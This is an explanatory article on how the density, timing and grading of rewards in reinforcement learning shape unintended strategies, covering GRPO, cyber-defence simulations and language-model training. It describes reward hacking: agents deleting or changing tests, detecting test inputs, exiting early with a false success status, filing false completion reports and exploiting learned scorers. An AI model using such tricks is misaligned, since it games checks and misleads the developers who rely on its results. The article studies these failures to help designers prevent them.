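# How reward density and timing shape the hidden strategies that reinforcement learning agents discover

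## What reward density and timing mean, with a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated computer network or a software repository, and some of its actions earn rewards. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designer specifies what earns reward, how much and when, but not how to do the task. The agent can therefore find strategies that nobody planned, including some that earn reward without doing the task.

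How often rewards come, when they come and how finely they grade success all affect which strategy an agent learns. Researchers disagree about how much each matters, partly because they use "dense" and "sparse" to mean different things.

### Policies, returns and credit

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The rule usually involves chance: for each situation, it gives every available action a probability. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *return* is the total reward the agent collects on the way, often with a lower weight on later rewards. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the return from step $t$ onward:

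$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the first reward after step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one. When it is 0.95, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts about 60% as much. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all random outcomes.

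When a reward comes at the end of a long episode, it is hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. This problem is called *credit assignment*. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) distinguishes a backward view (how past actions contributed to the present reward) from a forward view (how the present action will change future rewards). The problem has become harder as episodes have grown much longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the solution to an easy maths problem at about 500 tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. An agent that browses the web or repairs software routinely uses 100,000 tokens or more, over 10 to 100 turns or more, and often receives only one reward, at the end.

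A common way to turn such verdicts into a learning signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed for training a language model in mathematics. Earlier practice was to train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and to judge each attempt against the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. The model attempts the same question $G$ times (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes a *group-relative advantage*:

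$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean from an attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation shows how the attempt compares with the others in its group. A positive result makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Only the spread of rewards within the group drives the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, so a group with equal scores provides no learning signal.

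Basic GRPO does almost no credit assignment, since it gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Zhang notes that in long tasks, one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a trained model scores each reasoning step. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so it gets no credit for earlier steps.

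### Three meanings of "dense"

Many papers use "dense" for rewards that arrive at many moments. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) is one of the few to define density explicitly, as the share of all possible transitions between situations that carry a reward above the usual level. In one of its test environments, 3 of the 101 transitions carry such a reward, so the density is about 0.03. At the other extreme, *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) gives a language model a reward at every token of the program it writes. Its training system traces an error reported by a code checker back to the tokens responsible. It cannot trace a test result this way, so it spreads the result evenly over the whole program. This turns one rewarded moment into hundreds but adds no information about which line was at fault. A more exact term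 for this first property is *time density*, the number of moments in an episode that can carry a reward.

Work on code generation often uses "dense" to describe rewards that give partial credit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, with a pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The paper calls the pass-rate reward denser, as does *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But in Li and colleagues' experiments, both rewards arrive once, after the model has finished the program. They differ in how many values they can take, so *graded reward* is a clearer name for the pass-rate reward.

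An *outcome reward* is given for the final result and a *process reward* for an intermediate step, but some rewards called process rewards cover the whole attempt. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), for example, computes its process reward as the proportion of correct steps in a solution and combines that number with the verdict on the answer. The model therefore receives one graded reward for the whole attempt rather than a separate reward at each step.

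The remaining meaning is how often the agent meets the conditions for reward. Catacora Ocana and colleagues call an environment sparse when an agent that picks actions uniformly at random has almost no chance of a reward. The reward is usually hard to find because it is far away, but a nearby reward can be just as hard to find if it is available for only a few steps. Sparsity in this sense depends on the environment as well as the reward rule.

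In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) use "sparse" for rewards that agents can receive at every step. They trained agents to protect simulated networks over episodes of 100 steps. One of their "sparse" rewards gives +1 at each step on which the attacker holds no machine, so a defender that keeps the network clean receives it 100 times. One of their "dense" rewards subtracts a point for each captured machine at every step. The two rewards differ in which conditions count and in whether the amount depends on how many machines are captured. Bates and colleagues say that the sparse reward works partly because agents can meet its condition frequently, and that each episode begins in or near the goal state. Their results favour "sparse" rewards, but they are not evidence for giving a single reward at the end of a long task.

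### When a reward comes, how far it reaches and what it measures

Rewards can match in number, grading and frequency but arrive at different times. Molinghen and Lenaerts isolated the effect of timing in a grid world where teams of agents must get past lasers. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, using potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Then they delayed this reward by zero to four steps. The reward density stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies with shorter delays.

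*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. With delayed rewards, actions may affect the outcome all the time but with a lag, whereas with sparse rewards, a few rare decisions determine the outcome and most actions make no difference. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) has this confusion in its definitions, which sort rewards only by timing. It calls rewards "dense" if they arrive immediately, "delayed" if they arrive at the end of the episode, and "sparse" if they arrive anywhere in between. By that rule, the pass-rate reward that Li and colleagues call dense is delayed.

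Two training runs can receive the same reward at the same step but credit earlier actions differently. The credit depends on the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training judges an action. A low discount factor $\gamma$ shortens this horizon in practice. With $\gamma$ at 0, an action is credited only with the reward that immediately follows it. Designers also use discounts to express a preference. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct program by $\gamma$ once for every turn the model took, so that quick solutions earn more than slow ones. The same discount would also favour a quick incorrect program if it passed the tests.

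A reward can arrive promptly, at every step and in fine gradations, and still measure the wrong thing. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup for training agents to repair software. The agent works on a repository as it was before a known fix, and hidden tests on the finished code determine the reward. Passing these tests approximates a correct repair. Known ways to get the reward without making the repair include changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a status that signals success.

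### Hidden strategies and concealment

*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A *hidden strategy* earns reward in an unintended way that cannot be detected from the reward record alone. *SimHack* (2026) sets up an example with programming problems. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full set of tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In one version, the check runs a test function that the model can write for itself. In another, it runs only the examples printed in the problem, which a program can memorise. A real solution and a memorised one both earn 3.5 points, so the scores cannot be used to tell them apart. The experiment therefore logs a label for every attempt (hack, correct or other) next to its reward.

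*Concealment* is behaviour that misleads an observer about what the agent is doing. Hidden strategies often involve none. For example, anyone who opens a program that lists the memorised answers can see what it does. In the networks of Bates and colleagues, the attacker and the defender both move within a single step, so the attacker can capture a machine and the defender can win it back before the step ends. The reward depends on the state at the end of the step, so it does not reflect the capture. Two defenders with the same return may therefore differ in how many machines they let the attacker capture. Neither the agent nor the designer can observe these brief captures, so the agent has nothing to conceal. The researchers detected them by counting captured machines both during and at the end of each step and keeping the larger number. Better measurement of this kind is enough when a strategy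 is merely hidden, but when an agent also conceals what it is doing, its own reports become doubtful evidence.

### Finish, Loop and Fake

An invented task shows how these properties interact. An episode lasts at most 12 steps, and the designer wants the agent to pass three checkpoints and complete a job at the last step. Three strategies are open to it:

- **Finish** crosses all three checkpoints and completes the job at step 12.
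- **Loop** crosses the first checkpoint, turns back and crosses it again, six times in all, and never completes anything.
- **Fake** reports at step 2 that the job is complete. The report is false, but it ends the episode, and an automatic check accepts it 70% of the time.

The table gives the expected return of each strategy under four reward rules.

| Reward rule | Finish | Loop | Fake | Best |
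|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per crossing, +2 for accepted completion, no discount | 5 | 6 | 1.4 | Loop |
| +1 for accepted completion only, no discount | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Finish |
| +1 for accepted completion only, discount 0.95, payment on acceptance | 0.54 | 0 | 0.63 | Fake |
| +1 for accepted completion only, discount 0.95, payment always at step 12 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 | Finish |

Under the first rule, Finish earns five points, three for its crossings and two for completion. Loop earns six for its crossings, and Fake earns 70% of two, or 1.4. The designer added the checkpoint rewards to guide the agent along the route, but they make Loop the highest-scoring strategy. Without them, Finish would score highest.

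Discounting then undoes the repair. At 0.95 per step, a reward at step 12 has a weight of $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54, and a reward at step 2 has a weight of $0.95^2$, or 0.90. Fake succeeds less often than Finish, but its reward comes so much sooner that its return is higher, at 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 compared with 0.54. (The standard formula leaves the first reward at full weight, which would divide every discounted figure by 0.95 and change no ranking.) The two returns are equal when $\gamma^{10} = 0.7$, at a discount factor of about 0.965. Above that, Finish has the higher return. With the factor held at 0.95, Fake has the higher return under any check that accepts more than about 60% of false reports.

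Delaying every reward until step 12 removes Fake's advantage, because both strategies are then discounted equally and differ only in acceptance rate. The job, the check and the size of the reward are the same in the last three rows, so only the discount and the timing of the reward determine which strategy does better.

Partial credit need not lead to Loop. Suppose the designer awards a third of a point for each *different* checkpoint, in one sum at the end, and nothing for reports of completion. Finish then earns 1 point, Loop a third of a point and Fake nothing, which is the ranking the designer wants. This rule is dense in the sense that it gives partial credit, while the earlier checkpoint rewards were dense in the sense that they were frequent. Loop now earns less than Finish because the rule counts different checkpoints instead of crossings. Awarding the points at the end makes no difference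 to the ranking, since without a discount it would be the same if each third were awarded immediately.

The strategies also leave different reward records. Loop conceals nothing, and an itemised record shows six crossings and no completion, though a designer who looks only at totals may take a 6 for an unusually good run. Fake relies on a false report. When only completion is rewarded, an accepted Fake leaves a single entry of +1, just as Finish does. The designer can tell them apart if the reward arrives on acceptance, because Fake's entry is then dated step 2, but the two records are identical if the reward is held until step 12. The delay that makes Finish the better strategy therefore also removes the last trace of Fake from the rewards, and the designer would have to check something else, such as how long the episode ran.

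### The best strategy and the one that training finds

These figures rank strategies for an agent that already knows them, but a learner has to find them first. Suppose the learner has two choices at each step, starts by choosing at random, and can complete each strategy through only one sequence of choices. Finish needs 12 correct choices in a row, which happens on average once in $2^{12}$, or 4,096, episodes. Fake needs two, which happens on average once in 4. In a thousand random episodes, the learner can expect about 250 Fakes, about 175 of them accepted, and has roughly a 22% chance of seeing Finish at least once.

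Under the second rule in the table, the best strategy is Finish, but nearly all the early evidence favours Fake. The rule gives a reward at most once per episode, with no partial credit, so it would count as sparse in most papers. Yet random play earns that reward in more than one episode in six, almost always for a false report, so the rule is not sparse as Catacora Ocana and colleagues use the term.

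The group-relative advantage determines how that evidence changes the policy. Take a group of eight attempts in which one Fake succeeds and everything else scores 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful Fake gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other attempt gets −0.38. If a lucky Finish turns up in the same group, both winners get +1.73, because the formula doesn't distinguish between strategies. Finish's better record shows only over many groups, and by then the policy may be choosing Fake almost every time. The typical group then has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The advantages of accepted and rejected Fakes cancel on average, while a Finish would earn about +0.65 whenever it occurred, so training would still favour Finish if the agent tried it.

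Checkpoint rewards make the first steps of both Finish and Loop easier to find. Suppose the first checkpoint is two steps from the start and the second is four steps beyond it. A random episode then starts with a rewarded crossing of the first checkpoint one time in 4. From there, random choices take the agent straight on to the second checkpoint one time in 16, and back to cross the first again one time in 4.

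## The case for sparse rewards: pay only for the goal

The checkpoint rewards in the example made Finish easier to begin, but they also made Loop the highest-scoring strategy. One response is to leave out such rewards and reward only the completed job. Supporters accept that the agent may learn more slowly. They are more worried that added rewards could change which strategy is best without the designer noticing.

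### What an added reward commits the designer to

In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure what they want to happen in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". An added reward usually breaks this rule because it gives credit for a step the designer expects to be useful. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game.

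Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for example keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or staying in one lane. These rewards are reasonable hints about how to drive well, but all of them are wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated its hints from its measure of success. They warn that such hints can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so a designer who watches only the early progress may think the hints are working.

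Added rewards also set trade-offs between outcomes, because the return combines them all into a single number. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 per collision, crashing every 10 kilometres earns as much as staying parked. Knox and colleagues worked out the implied trade-offs in nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher return to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American manages, though one was for a racing game. The designers probably didn't choose these trade-offs on purpose. In all eight cases where they explained how they had designed the reward, they had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

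Rewarding only the goal does not solve this problem when the goal has several parts. Driving well involves safety, speed, comfort and fuel, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Knox and colleagues also count a missing term as a possible fault, because leaving a term out of the reward gives it zero weight. The argument for sparse rewards is therefore strongest where success is a single condition that a program can check.

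Agents can also exploit added rewards. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of methods for training language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that every shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. They consider sparse rewards harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. The usual example is a boat-racing agent that circled to collect the same bonus items and never finished the race.

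*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system that rewards language-model agents for good working habits, such as trying a fix, testing it and trying again. A language model judges whether the agent has done this, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The designers responded by adding a penalty of one point for repeated commands and other known tricks. An agent cannot earn points from a penalty, but this one covers only the tricks on the designers' list.

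Yang and colleagues also say that sparse rewards let agents find strategies their designers would not have thought of. Their example is "Move 37", a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. But this freedom also allows bad methods, and the survey warns that models trained with sparse rewards can be right for the wrong reasons.

### Five rewards in two simulated networks

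Bates and colleagues directly tested the sparse view in cyber-defence experiments. Their first environment, Yawning Titan, is a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and can spread only from machines it already holds. It attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds unless the defender has prevented it. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine to a clean state. In an extended version, the defender can also place a decoy, which can block an attack in advance. The researchers compared having the attacker always move first within a step, having the defender always move first, and choosing the order at random.

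The second environment, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of a simulator built for a public competition. It has 13 machines in three linked subnetworks (user, enterprise and operational). The attacker tries to move from a user machine to a critical server in the operational subnetwork, and the defender has 145 possible actions.

Bates and colleagues trained 25 policies for each combination of reward, network and move order, and tested each one over 1,000 episodes. The main results come from PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict future reward.

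The returns of these agents are not comparable, because the rewards use different scales. The researchers therefore counted the captured machines during each step and at its end, and compared all the agents by the larger count, which they call the *ground-truth score*. A lower score is better. When the attacker moved first and the defender had no decoys, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned a perfect return of 100. Their ground-truth score was 0.9, because the attacker captured a machine on nine steps out of ten and the defender won it back each time. No defender can do better in that setting, but the return alone suggests that the attacker never got in.

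The table lists the five rewards and the average scores. The Yawning Titan figures are for the version with decoys and cover all network sizes and move orders.

| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan, per step | Captured machines, Yawning Titan | Captured machines, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no machine is captured, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is captured | 2.69 | 1.29 |
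| Complex dense | −1 per captured machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Simple dense | −1 per captured machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are captured | 10.29 | 2.77 |

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward also requires the attacker to still be in the user subnetwork. The sparse penalty applies when the attacker disrupts the critical server. The complex dense reward is the simulator's default.

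The advantage of the two best sparse rewards was largest on big networks. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker moved first, all 25 runs with each of these rewards reached the best possible score. When the defender moved first, 23 runs with the sparse positive reward and 24 with the positive-negative one did so. No run with either dense reward reached it under either order. A random move order was much harder for every agent. Agents trained with the two sparse rewards then lost an average of 27 and 18 machines, compared with 31 and 32 for the dense rewards. But the best sparse runs lost less than one machine on average, while the best dense runs lost about 27.

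### Why the simple dense reward did worse

The designer's mistaken guesses cannot explain all of this gap. The complex dense reward contains guesses, such as a penalty of 0.5 for restoring a machine and 0.25 for placing a decoy, but the simple dense reward contains none. It counts captured machines at the end of each step, which is close to what the ground-truth score measures.

When the attacker moves first, a defender can end every step with a clean network by restoring the entry machine each time. This strategy earns the maximum score under both the sparse positive reward (100 points) and the simple dense reward (0 points), but it was harder to learn from the dense one. On the 50-machine network with decoys, agents found it in all 25 runs with the sparse reward and in none with the dense reward.

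Bates and colleagues used 10 machines to test whether the sign of the reward was responsible. Changing the sparse reward from +1 and 0 to 0 and −1 mostly made little difference. A dense reward of +1 per clean machine did about as badly as the dense penalties.

The size of the rewards may matter more. In a further test, adding a constant to the sparse reward could badly disrupt learning. The prediction network then had to fit large values, and its errors used up a limit on update size that it shared with the policy network. A dense reward that can subtract 50 points per step also produces large values. The researchers did not test a dense reward scaled down to the range of the sparse one, so some of its disadvantage may come from scale rather than density.

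### Restoring machines and protecting the server

MiniCAGE's default reward shows how the relative sizes of penalties can distort behaviour. The defender loses 1 point for restoring any machine, but only 0.1 points per step for a captured user machine. Going by these penalties alone, restoring a user machine is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than ten steps. But the attacker has to pass through user machines to reach the critical server.

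Agents trained on the default reward restored machines about 86 times per 100-step episode, 57 of them on enterprise machines. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored machines about 66 times, nearly always user machines, although nothing penalised them for restoring. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode against the sparse-reward agents and 21.8 times against the default-reward agents. Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward can lead agents to use an action that has drawbacks sparingly, without penalising it.

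The Yawning Titan results do not support this as a general rule. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the two best sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 88 and 81 steps for agents trained on the dense rewards. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive agents hardly ever restored anything and placed decoys instead. In both cases the agents did what kept the network clean, however costly that would be in practice. A designer who needs to limit restorations would still have to build that limit into the reward or impose it some other way.

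The advantage in MiniCAGE is also small. The sparse positive agents lost 1.29 machines on average and the default agents 1.41, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse positive agents lost more machines, 3.11 compared with 2.02. The attacker also disrupted their critical server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward had even more disruptions, 2.56 per episode, although that reward subtracts a point for each one.

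Bates and colleagues also rescored the agents with the default reward, which subtracts 10 points for a disruption. The sparse positive agents had a better median score per step (−0.97 against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99), as expected of agents that usually do well but occasionally fail badly. The researchers suggest that more tuning might remove these failures. They also suggest that sacrificing enterprise machines may be the best way to protect the server, though they consider this untenable in a real network.

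Which agent is better depends partly on the weights built into the ground-truth score. The score counts the critical server the same as any user's computer, so an organisation that cares far more about the server could reasonably prefer the default agents.

The evidence on reliability is mixed too. In a summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues describe training with the simplest sparse rewards as far more reproducible. Training in Yawning Titan fluctuated much less over time with sparse rewards, but on the paper's measure of how much results differ between runs, the sparse positive and simple dense rewards tied at 0.12. In MiniCAGE, the default reward was more consistent, at 0.31 compared with 0.46.

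### When the sparse reward really is rare

Every episode begins in the goal state, a clean network, so the agent only has to learn to stay there, which is easier than finding that state through a long series of correct actions.

In *Less is more?*, an earlier paper on Yawning Titan, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe a setting without this advantage. The defender moves first and has no decoys, so the network can be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, which happens on about 10% of steps. The sparse positive reward still gave better results than the simple dense one on 2 and 5 machines. On 10 machines, however, the sparse agents lost an average of 3.91 machines and the dense agents 1.76, and on 50 machines they lost 12.68 and 8.30. Decoys reversed this result because they let the defender prevent captures and so earn the sparse reward regularly. With decoys,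 the sparse agents lost no machines on networks of up to 20.

Their 2026 paper shows that changes other than adding a dense reward can also help. In the same setting without decoys, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward reached the best possible score in all 25 runs on 10 machines. This reward adds a penalty when the whole network falls. Untrained defenders often let that happen, so the penalty may have provided a signal before the positive reward became common. Agents trained with the plain sparse positive reward also succeeded in all 25 runs once the researchers separated PPO's two neural networks and tuned its settings. The researchers did not report making these changes for the dense reward.

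The choice of algorithm also mattered elsewhere. With DQN, which learns a value for each action, the two best sparse rewards again had the best averages in Yawning Titan. But when the defender moved first, the simple dense reward did best, with 0.77 captured machines compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for those two sparse rewards.

The sparse penalty failed for a different reason. It applies only when the attacker holds every machine, so a defender that saves one machine out of 50 gets the same return as one that saves 49. Bates and colleagues explain that the training signal weakens as the agent improves, because total defeats become rare. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, agents trained with this penalty averaged a return of 0.0, the highest possible, but still lost an average of 9.3 machines.

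A reward can work well even if it gives fewer penalties as the agent improves. This was true of the version of the sparse positive reward that gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Its penalties stop only when the network is clean, whereas the failed reward's penalties stop long before that.

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards tied to the goal as the default in cyber defence and advise against rewards that depend only on a bad outcome. They do not extend this recommendation to all safety-critical tasks, since others may not start so close to the goal. Their simulated attackers take turns with the defender, while real attackers do not and may also adapt. Among dense rewards, they did not test potential-based shaping, which does not change which strategy is best, and they are unsure whether it is feasible when the defender sees only part of the network.

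### Checkable answers for language models

A similar argument is common in work on language models, where the goal is often a final answer that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason with two equally weighted, rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for presenting it in the required format. For reasoning tasks, the developers avoided neural networks trained to score answers or steps because they had seen models hack such scorers during large-scale training.

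*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives further reasons to prefer a rule to a learned scorer. A rule takes almost no compute and gives the same answer the same score every time. Developers know what it computes, so they can reason about what the training encourages. A learned scorer only approximates the designer's judgement, and the model can find answers on which the approximation is wrong. The guide recommends learned scorers for the many goals that a rule cannot check, such as being helpful in open-ended conversation.

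Others apply the argument to the choice between rewarding answers (outcome rewards) and rewarding steps (process rewards). *VeriGate* (2026) states that outcome rewards are difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", where the verifier is whatever checks the answer. It warns that the learned models that score steps can be biased and open to hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls process rewards easier to hack if designers specify them badly.

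*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that, in a large set of scored maths solutions, the standard deviation of length was 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. The survey infers that step scores are noisier and that models can more easily exploit them with long, empty steps. This is weak evidence for sparse rewards, since variation in length does not show how easily a model can fool the scorer.

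These arguments combine the choice between scoring answers and scoring steps with the choice between a rule and a learned scorer. Researchers often use a rule for answers and a learned scorer for steps, because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one but can seldom judge a line of reasoning. The experience reported in *DeepSeek-R1* is evidence against learned scorers of both answers and steps, but not against rules that check steps, such as the penalty for repeated commands in *Lean4AgenticRL*.

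*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) objects that checking only the answer also leaves the work before it unconstrained. An agent may call a search tool as required, ignore the results and guess. The answer check itself is not always sound either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of answer checkers for mathematics, found that models in training exploited a weakness in the checker and received inflated rewards. It warns of risks in both rule-based and learned checkers.

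Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where the size of such errors can be measured. A model decides whether a set of rules permits an access request and cites its reasons. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can list every minimal set of reasons that would justify each decision. Gandhudi trained models against seven deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt. One of the seven checked only the outcome, and such verifiers "saturate and stop teaching". Once nearly every attempt earns full reward, the reward no longer distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, much as the sparse penalty in Yawning Titan could not distinguish a defender that lost one machine from one that lost 49.

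## The case for dense rewards: give the learner feedback on partial success

Gandhudi's experiment showed that a learner has nothing to compare when a verifier gives full reward to nearly every attempt. The same problem arises when nearly every attempt fails, because the learner cannot tell which failures came close. This is the main argument for dense rewards, which give partial credit for successes such as a half-right answer or a correct first step. Supporters also expect this feedback to steer the learner towards the intended method, since a shortcut to the final answer usually skips the steps that earn credit.

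### How often a group provides no signal

For GRPO, the size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, each worth 1 or 0. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In both cases every reward equals the group's mean, so every group-relative advantage is zero. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, therefore gives the probability that a group provides no signal as

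$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With five attempts per question and a 5% success rate, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.95^5$, or 0.77. About 77% of groups therefore contribute nothing to learning, although nearly all the attempts in them were wrong. At a 1% success rate the share is 95%, and at 50% it is 6%. Larger groups reduce this share but take more compute to generate. At a 5% success rate, the share falls to 44% with 16 attempts per question and to 4% with 64.

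This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If difficulty varies, more groups provide no signal. For example, a model that solves a tenth of the questions half the time and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 5%, but 91% of its groups of five provide no signal.

Measurements on real training data are in the same range. Koyluoglu had an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters attempt each of 37,970 maths problems eight times. On 51.4% of them, all eight attempts were right or all eight were wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports unanimous groups of eight in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps on competition mathematics. The share rose from 53.6% early to 61.8% late in training. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to log this share from the first step, and to respond with either a reward that has a range of values or an algorithm that rejects unanimous groups.

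A graded reward helps mainly on hard questions, because it can give different scores to eight wrong answers but not to eight perfect ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers some evidence that hard questions are the ones that matter. Across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated with performance at −0.86. But weaker models fail on more problems whatever the cause of their weakness, so the correlation does not show that a lack of training signal on those problems made them weaker.

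A lack of reward signal can also push a model into a shortcut. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on chains of linear equations written as word problems about the prices of dishes. They removed a necessary equation from half of the problems, so the correct answer to those was "Unknown". Before training, the models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable problems. After GRPO training, all three answered "Unknown" every time, scoring 100% on the unanswerable half and 0% on the other.

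The formula suggests how this happened. On answerable problems, every attempt in nearly every group failed, which provided no signal. On unanswerable ones, an occasional "Unknown" earned more reward than the rest of its group and became more likely. This strategy is hidden because a correct "Unknown" earns the same reward whether or not the model has worked through the equations.

### The origin of process supervision

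The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first thorough test of process supervision, which gives language models feedback on each reasoning step. It measured how often models got the final answer to primary-school maths problems wrong, and how often solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step. A model trained only on whether its answers were correct got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger. In one solution, the model trained on answer correctness reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of that model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's.

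This comparison covers outcome rewards and imitation but not step rewards. Uesato and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with two learned scorers, starting from the imitation model. With the scorer trained on human step labels, 3.8% of solutions with correct final answers contained bad steps, compared with 3.4% for the scorer trained only on final answers. The second scorer had apparently learned to recognise sound steps without step labels. The researchers cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces a right answer. They also argued, without testing it, that judging each action separately removes an agent's incentive to tamper with its later feedback.

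In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI scaled the idea up. They trained a scorer on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. When the scorer chose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, well above the rate for a scorer trained on final results. They attribute the gain to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives little information, while step labels show where the first error is.

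The model that wrote the solutions was not trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that step labels produce a better judge, but not how a policy behaves when it is trained to score well with that judge. The hacking that *VeriGate* warns of could occur during such training.

### A small search agent under three rewards

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues tested partial credit more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* by changing only the reward. They used GRPO with groups of five to train a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions require two to four linked facts, so the agent often has to read one result before it can write the next query. Each attempt can use up to 10 turns and 8,192 tokens.

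The three rewards all arrive once, at the end of an attempt, so they differ in grading and not in time density:

- The **all-or-nothing reward** is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise.
- The **word-overlap reward** gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of the agent's words that are in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that the agent gave. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" earns 0.67.
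- The **floored reward** is the same, except that an answer with no correct words still earns 0.1 if its format is valid.

The researchers trained three seeds with each reward and tested the agents on 51,713 questions from seven collections, six of which they had not used in training. The untrained model answered 9.2% of the questions with an exact match. The runs differed in length, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, which all nine runs completed.

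| Measure | All-or-nothing | Word overlap | Floored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match by step 180, mean | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| The same for each seed | 0.301, 0.264, 0.249 | 0.313, 0.283, 0.318 | 0.322, 0.292, 0.308 |
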